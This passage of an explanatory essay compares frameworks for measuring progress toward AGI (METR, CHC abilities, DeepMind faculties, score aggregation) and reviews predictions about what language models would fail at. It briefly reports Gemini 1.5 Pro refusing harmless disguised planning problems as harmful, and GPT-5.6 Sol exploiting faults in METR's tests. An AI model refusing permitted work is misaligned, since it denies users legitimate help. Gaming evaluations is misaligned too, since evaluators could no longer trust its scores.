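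METR has since moved towards other kinds of test. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks related to AI research, including a version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. Its November update was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and the full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If the summary is accurate, long time horizons on work that can be checked overstate what models can do when success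 is a matter of judgement.

### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. They decide which abilities to include using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human abilities that underlies most major intelligence tests. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six of the theory's physical or sensory domains. Each of the remaining ten domains is worth ten points, and a score of 100 would be AGI.

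| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what was discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
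| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after it has been rotated | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero on storing new memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues call perhaps the most significant bottleneck. They also warn that the total score can mislead, because a system with 90 points and no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

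The framework specifies tasks, and anyone can grade a model on them by hand with whatever tests seem best. This makes it harder for developers to train for a fixed set of questions, but two graders may give the same model different totals. The scores are also old. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and no later scoring seems to have replaced the 2025 scores, which *A minimal dynamical model* was still using in November 2026. Newer models would probably score differently on some entries. For example, GPT-5 got no points for inferring an unstated rule from feedback, but GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3.

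### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) objected that earlier measures didn't cover all of human cognition and lacked good comparisons with people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, they propose a different list, with eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

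Their protocol has three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and be checked by an independent group.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of people whom the system outperforms. The ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

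The choice of baseline matters a lot. A system above the human median on all ten faculties may sound merely average, but most people wouldn't manage it. If the faculties were independent, the proportion of people above the median on all of them would be:

0.5^10 ≈ 0.1%

Burnell and colleagues treat a score below the median on even one faculty as a significant weakness. By that standard, most individual adults have a significant weakness too. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so more people reach the median on every faculty than if the faculties were independent, but the proportion is still below half unless the faculties are perfectly correlated. The rule makes more sense if AGI has to match what people can do collectively than if it has to match one typical person.

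Burnell and colleagues profile only imaginary systems. They say existing tests have large gaps in their coverage of learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. In March 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these faculties and of executive functions. The results were due on 1 June. Even good entries wouldn't provide a complete profile of a model, because the competition asked for tests. DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a complete profile of any real model.

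### Abilities and mechanisms

Neither list is a theory of how a mind works, although both look like lists of its parts. *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes tasks as measuring instruments and abilities as constructs, meaning that researchers infer abilities from patterns in the results. CHC theory comes largely from factor analysis, in which psychologists give many tests to many people and look for groups of tests on which the same people do well. If people with large vocabularies also tend to know a lot of history, one broad ability may account for both. Factor analysis describes how people differ from one another, but it doesn't identify the processes inside a person that produce either score.

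Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its horsepower, which blurs the difference between abilities and the components that produce them. The ten abilities are more like measurements of a car's acceleration and top speed than like its pistons. A low score shows that something is wrong with the system, but not which component is responsible.

The patterns found among human abilities may not hold for machines. A person who had never been able to store new memories couldn't have learned calculus. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero on memory storage, because it learned its mathematics during training and the storage tests measure what it keeps afterwards. This weakens any argument that lacking an ability must severely limit a machine because it would severely limit a person.

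Burnell and colleagues cite Marr and say that their list concerns what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. They don't divide memory into short-term and long-term stores, because those are mechanisms of the human brain that a machine may not share. Hendrycks and colleagues are less neutral about mechanism. They use the term "capability contortions" for strengths that hide weaknesses, such as putting a whole codebase into a model's input because the model can't remember it from last week. They also call retrieval from outside documents a poor substitute for a memory that learns from experience, and suggest a module that continually adjusts the model's parameters.

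Suppose two assistants can both say what a user discussed yesterday. One saved a note and looked it up, while the other updated its parameters. Under DeepMind's framework, they would be rated the same if they did equally well on all its memory tasks. A grader who shares Hendrycks and colleagues' suspicion of contortions might give the note-taker less credit, although the test question requires only the answer. A profile is therefore compatible with the view that only performance matters. Someone who holds the cognitive-architecture view can use the same profile, but has to argue separately that a low score comes from a missing part.

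### Combining the scores

Suppose a system is at the 95th percentile on eight faculties and at the 5th on the other two. The scores can be combined in several ways:

mean = (8 × 95 + 2 × 5) / 10 = 77

geometric mean = (95^8 × 5^2)^(1/10) ≈ 53

minimum = 5

The mean lets strengths make up for weaknesses. This is reasonable if intelligence is a total amount of ability, or if an employer can give the system only the work it does well. The geometric mean suits the view that abilities work together. If a system has a 90% chance of remembering a fact and a 10% chance of reasoning about it correctly, it has a 9% chance of completing a task that requires both. The minimum, which makes every faculty indispensable, fits a strict definition of AGI as the ability to do anything cognitive that people can do, since one missing faculty would make some tasks impossible.

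These choices also affect what counts as progress. Raising one weak faculty from 5 to 10 adds half a point to the mean, and so does raising a strong one from 95 to 100. The geometric mean rises by almost four points in the first case and by about a quarter of a point in the second. The minimum doesn't change in either case, because at least one faculty is still at 5.

Averaging percentiles is also crude, because equal gaps in percentile aren't equal gaps in ability. If ability follows a bell curve, averaging the percentiles' positions on the curve and converting the result back to a percentile gives 84 instead of 77.

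Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the simple mean exaggerates progress because general intelligence requires adequate ability everywhere. Fourati uses a family of averages:

M(p) = (average of score^p)^(1/p)

When p is 1, M(p) is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores count for more, and M(p) approaches the geometric mean at 0 and the minimum at minus infinity. Fourati averages M(p) over values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

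Fourati also reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but this figure is largely arbitrary. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which makes the true geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced the zero with one in a million. Using one in a billion instead would have given 8%. If GPT-5's storage score rose to three points out of ten, its mean on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale would rise only from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would rise from zero to 54%.

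As further support, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to the Pro version's score of about 18% on ARC-AGI-2. The two scales are unrelated, so the scores could be close by chance. Later models scored over 90% on ARC-AGI-2 within about a year, so even a strict average across faculties shouldn't be used to forecast results on one kind of puzzle.

### Testing the model or the system

A profile also depends on what is being tested. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work, the parts may be hard to separate, and results for the model alone wouldn't show how the product performs. They accept the awkward consequence that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

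Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system is allowed to search the internet, a history question no longer tests its memory. Burnell and colleagues suggest deciding case by case which tools to allow, and giving human participants the same ones. Using the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the history question still tests searching rather than memory.

The effect is large even without external tools. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without a chain of thought and roughly estimated its 50% time horizon at 15 to 40 minutes. METR estimated horizons of many hours for earlier models that could write out their reasoning and use tools. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show why anyone describing what a model can do should specify whether it may write out its reasoning.

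Employers should test the whole system to find out whether an agent can do a job. Anyone who wants to know what the network learned from prediction and later training should also test it alone. Reporting both results, as ARC Prize did with two harnesses for Astra, shows how much performance depends on the software around the model.

### Are human faculties the wrong yardstick?

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Yann LeCun, argues that people aren't general at all. Evolution made them good at what mattered for survival, and they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is often called the best chess player in history, yet an ordinary computer program plays far better. On this view, it is circular to call human abilities "general" and then measure machines against them.

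Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. They say brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

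They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem averages over all possible problems, most of which have no useful pattern, so it doesn't rule out a machine that is good at nearly all the problems people face.

The argument is a fair objection to the word "general", but human comparisons are still useful because many people who ask about AGI want to know whether machines can do what people do. The proposed replacement, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, also relies partly on comparison with people. It means a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important they can do, and can also do tasks that people can't. Goldfeder and colleagues say that speed of learning is a clear way to measure this, but testers would still have to choose which tasks are important and how much earlier practice to allow.

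Burnell and colleagues partly agree with the criticism. They expect that some aspects of human cognition may not matter for machines, and that machines will have useful abilities that people lack, such as sensing distances with lasers. A human profile can't measure those abilities, but it can still show where a machine falls short of people.

### Verdicts on current models

| Standard | What it says of current models | Does mechanism enter? |
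|---|---|---|
| Almost all cognitive tasks a person can do, as Chen and colleagues judge it | AGI has arrived | No |
| OpenAI's charter | Not AGI on a plain reading, since much valuable work is physical | No |
| Levels of AGI | "Emerging AGI" when the framework appeared; no settled rating since | No |
| METR's time horizon | At least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, mainly on software tasks; sets no threshold for AGI | Only in deciding whether a success was cheating |
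| Ten CHC abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | GPT-5 at 57% in 2025, with zero for memory storage; no newer score | Not in the tasks, but it affects how they interpret workarounds |
| DeepMind's ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | No published profile of a real model | No |
| Efficient learning of new skills (Chollet, ARC Prize) | Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness; ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI | Prior knowledge and practice count, but internal design doesn't |
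| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (Goldfeder and colleagues) | No score | Not in the definition, though they favour world models as a way to reach it |
| Intelligence as a process (Richardson and colleagues) | Some features present; none of the agents they rated chooses its own problems | Yes, it is part of the definition |

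## Which view has better predicted what models would fail at?

Most standards of general intelligence don't depend on how a system works, but a theory of how it works can still be useful if it predicts which failures will last. Since 2022, critics of language models have named things that the models would never do, or wouldn't do by a certain year. People who expected more computing power to be enough have predicted when the models would succeed. Some of these predictions are now old enough to check.

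### Predicted failures that disappeared

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, Yann LeCun said that a model trained on text, even a "GPT 5000", was "never going to learn" that an object on a table moves when you push the table. His reason was that "there's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this".

Today's chatbots get the question right. This isn't a clean test, because the interview has been online since 2022 and newer models may have been trained on the answer. Many were also trained on images. The example was a poor choice regardless. LeCun argued that text contains only a tiny part of what we need to know about the world, which may well be true of a skill such as catching a falling cup. But people write constantly about trays, trains and removal vans, and a model can learn from such texts that things on a moving surface usually move with it, even if no text states the rule.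 Othello-GPT similarly learned when a disc changes colour without being told.

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University made a broader claim, that language models can't plan, and tested it for years on the same problems. The group's benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022), uses Blocksworld, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. Its main set has 600 problems with three to five blocks and plans of two to 16 steps. The benchmark paper called language models "pretty ineffective in reasoning about actions and change". In February 2024, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) argued that "LLMs cannot plan themselves" but could suggest plans for other software to check. A month later, *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) reported that models did worse when they checked their own work.

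The group proposed that the models retrieved something close to a familiar plan instead of working one out. If so, renaming the actions should ruin their performance, even though the problem stays the same. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) confirmed this for the models available before September 2024. The best one solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, but every model solved fewer than 5% of the disguised ones. GPT-4 solved only 10% when the prompt explained how to translate the new names back. A solver that could both plan with blocks and translate the names should have done much better.

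Then OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview. Within a week, Valmeekam and colleagues found that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, or 37.3% when random strings replaced the names. But it solved only 23.6% of longer problems, which had six to 20 blocks and needed plans of at least 20 steps. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reported that it scored 94% on delivery problems, and 52% when the names were disguised.

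The weakness on long plans has largely gone too. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new problems of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran conventional planning programs, which search systematically through possible actions, for up to 30 minutes per problem.

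| Solver | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Recall may have helped Gemini, whose chain of thought often identified the puzzle behind the random names, but only for four of the eight kinds. The random names reduced the number of problems it solved by seven both for those four kinds and for the other four. If its success had depended on identifying the puzzle, they should have hurt it more on the other four. Some of the plans were more than 200 steps long, which is hard to reconcile with the view that small errors must ruin any long output.

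*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports an even more lopsided result, in which GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld problems and the planner Fast Downward solved 13. But the researchers deliberately chose problems that would be hard for conventional planners, and gave them only five minutes each.

### Predicted failures that persisted

Some of the group's other criticisms have held up. Valmeekam and colleagues criticized o1-preview as slow, expensive and unable to guarantee a correct plan. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 of their problems in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. Corrêa and colleagues agree that language models still use vastly more energy than conventional planners and offer no guarantees. They also say conventional planners keep a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan.

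*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel et al., 2026) tested separate parts of planning, such as saying which actions are possible in a given situation. With a few exceptions, the models scored below 65%. These scores can be consistent with plans of 200 valid steps, because a planner needs only one suitable action at each step, while listing every possible action requires checking them all. The result suggests that a model can plan well without mastering every skill that a textbook would treat as part of planning.

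Gary Marcus made a longer list of predicted failures after Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. In an open letter of 31 May 2022, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to:

- "watch a movie and tell you accurately what is going on"
- "read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character, conflicts, motivations"
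- "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen"
- "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a description or from talking to a non-expert
- "take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature" and put them into a form that a computer can check

He offered to bet $100,000 and would lose if AI managed three of the five. He later clarified that a single system had to do all three. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) raised the stake in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, but Musk hadn't replied a week after the original letter.

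None of the five predictions has reached its deadline, so it is too early to count them as lasting failures. The kitchen prediction looks safest. The one about novels looks weakest, since forecasters on the website Metaculus have put the chance of AI doing that task before 2030 at 99%. They gave 90% for the proofs and 96% for AI doing more than two of the five tasks, which would make Marcus lose on his original terms.

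The same forecasters expected him to win a different bet. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed in December 2024 on ten tasks. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of his. Those terms break even for Brundage only if his chance of winning is p, where:

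2,000p = 20,000(1 − p), so p ≈ 91%

Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him 17%, on the forecasts of 54 people.

The difference comes from the tasks. Marcus and Brundage kept four of the original five and dropped cooking because they excluded physical tasks. They added others, such as writing short biographies without invented facts, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and learning almost any new video game within hours. (GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games are relevant to the video game task, though those games are much simpler than most commercial ones.) The list also includes writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. A reader commented under the announcement that these three demand more than AGI should. Brundage needs AI to do at least one of them even if it can do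 all seven of the other tasks, so Marcus could win even if every weakness he attributes to language models had disappeared.

### Forecasts of AGI that came due

In 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human" before 2026. Marcus quotes his reasoning at length in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, an open letter offering to bet against the prediction. Musk argued from computing hardware, which he thought was growing at least tenfold every year, and from software breakthroughs. This forecast based on scaling failed on any ordinary reading. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, succeeded only about half the time on software tasks that take people three hours, and it kept nothing from one session to the next.

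In *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Marcus recalls that many people expected language models to reach AGI by 2025. He is a party to the dispute, and some of his evidence is internet memes, but Musk's forecast was widely reported at the time.

Specialists' forecasts seem to have erred in the opposite direction. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that the median expert it surveyed was probably underestimating progress. This doesn't support Musk's date, because a forecaster can underestimate how fast scores will rise and still be right that high scores won't amount to AGI by a particular year.

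### Failures that neither side predicted

Valmeekam and colleagues gave some models a worked example before the Blocksworld problem, and many did worse. Llama 3 70B solved 34% of the problems without an example and 13% with one. This result is odd on either view, since an example should help both a system that copies patterns and one that reasons. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused the disguised problems as harmful.

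More capable models also made new kinds of mistakes. Earlier models almost never said that a problem was impossible, even when it was. o1-preview correctly recognised 27% of the impossible Blocksworld problems, but it also called 11.5% of the solvable problems with random names impossible. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol was capable enough to exploit faults in METR's tests. AI safety researchers had warned about this for years, but nobody would expect it from either the view that models only match text or the view that scaling will be enough.

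### Theory or general caution?

A correct prediction supports a theory only if people who reject the theory would have found the outcome less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who distrusts all bold forecasts gave Musk's 2025 date a 95% chance of failing, while someone who thinks language models lack world models gave it 99%. When the date passes, the odds in favour of the theory about world models rise by a factor of only:

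0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.04

Marcus's 2022 letter is a good example of this problem. He guaranteed that Tesla wouldn't ship cars that could drive themselves anywhere without human help "this year or next", and he was right. His theoretical reason was that systems trained on large amounts of data struggle with rare situations. But he also pointed out that since 2015 Musk had been promising such cars within about two years. That record was enough to make the prediction, so the fact that it came true is only weak evidence for the theory.

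The disguised planning problems are better evidence. Someone who was merely cautious about language models would have no reason to expect that renaming a block-stacking action would ruin a model's performance, but the retrieval theory predicts it. McCoy and colleagues made a similarly specific prediction, arguing from the training objective that GPT-4 would do worse when the right answer was unlikely text. Both effects were real, and both shrank in reasoning models. With random names, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer problems, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. These theories predicted well where the models of their time would fail, but those failures were much less permanent than "can't" suggests.

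People who expected scaling to be enough were right that many failures would shrink, but the planning results don't show that size alone was responsible. GPT-4.1, a large, recent model without a chain of thought, solved 20 of the 360 problems. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's improvement mainly to training for problems that require reasoning.

### Who changed their minds?

Valmeekam and colleagues revised their view within a week. They had regarded language models as "approximate retrievers" but now described o1 as an "approximate reasoner" of a fundamentally different kind. This let them keep the claim that ordinary language models can't plan. The distinction is reasonable, because reinforcement learning changes the training objective. But they also speculated that o1 might run an additional search procedure when it answered. DeepSeek-R1, whose developers published its design, is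 a transformer that simply writes out its chain of thought one token at a time. The claim that language models can't plan was wrong if it was meant to cover every system of that kind.

Critics have since turned to the chain of thought. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues that treating the intermediate text as thinking is wishful, and that other explanations better account for why it helps. This may be correct, but it is harder to prove wrong than the older claim, because it doesn't by itself predict that models will fail at a particular task.

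Marcus says he hasn't changed his mind. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, he grants that developers have fixed many specific mistakes but still blames the remaining ones on a lack of world models, as he did in 2019. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he traces a related argument, that neural networks extrapolate poorly beyond their training data, to an experiment with infants that he published in 1999. When Astra did well on unfamiliar games, he said its notes resembled the symbolic world models he had called for. That reply is consistent, but it makes his theory hard to refute. If failure counts as evidence that a system has no world model, and success as evidence that it has acquired one, researchers need a way to check for the world model without relying on the score.

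LeCun still holds that text isn't enough, despite his failed prediction about the table. François Chollet is the clearest case of a critic who changed his forecast. He moved his date for AGI earlier after scores on his own benchmark rose. Musk's record on self-driving cars suggests that optimists can also be wrong repeatedly and postpone the date without changing their method.

### Which predictions do people remember?

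These examples are not a fair sample of what either side predicted. People repeat LeCun's table example and Musk's date because both failed so plainly. A critic who got ten of 20 predictions right could look very good or very bad at predicting, depending on who chose the quotations. Wording also affects the record, because a claim that models will "never" do something can be disproved but not confirmed, so a list of such claims can only get worse over time.

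Publishing a failure may also help developers fix it. They read the critics and can train their next model on the examples the last one failed on. The critic then seems to have been wrong, even if the new model still fails on slightly different examples.

PlanBench avoids some of these problems because the same group gave the same 600 problems to each new model, whatever the result. But reusing a fixed set risks contamination, and Valmeekam and colleagues say that its scores are only an upper limit on a model's planning ability. The bet between Marcus and Brundage has a deadline and a panel of judges, but the two men changed its terms after Daniel Litt raised concerns about how the task on proofs was set up. They narrowed the task to 20 papers that rely on results already available in computer-checkable form. Most public predictions about AI have neither a fixed test nor a judge, so each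 side can decide for itself whether it was right.
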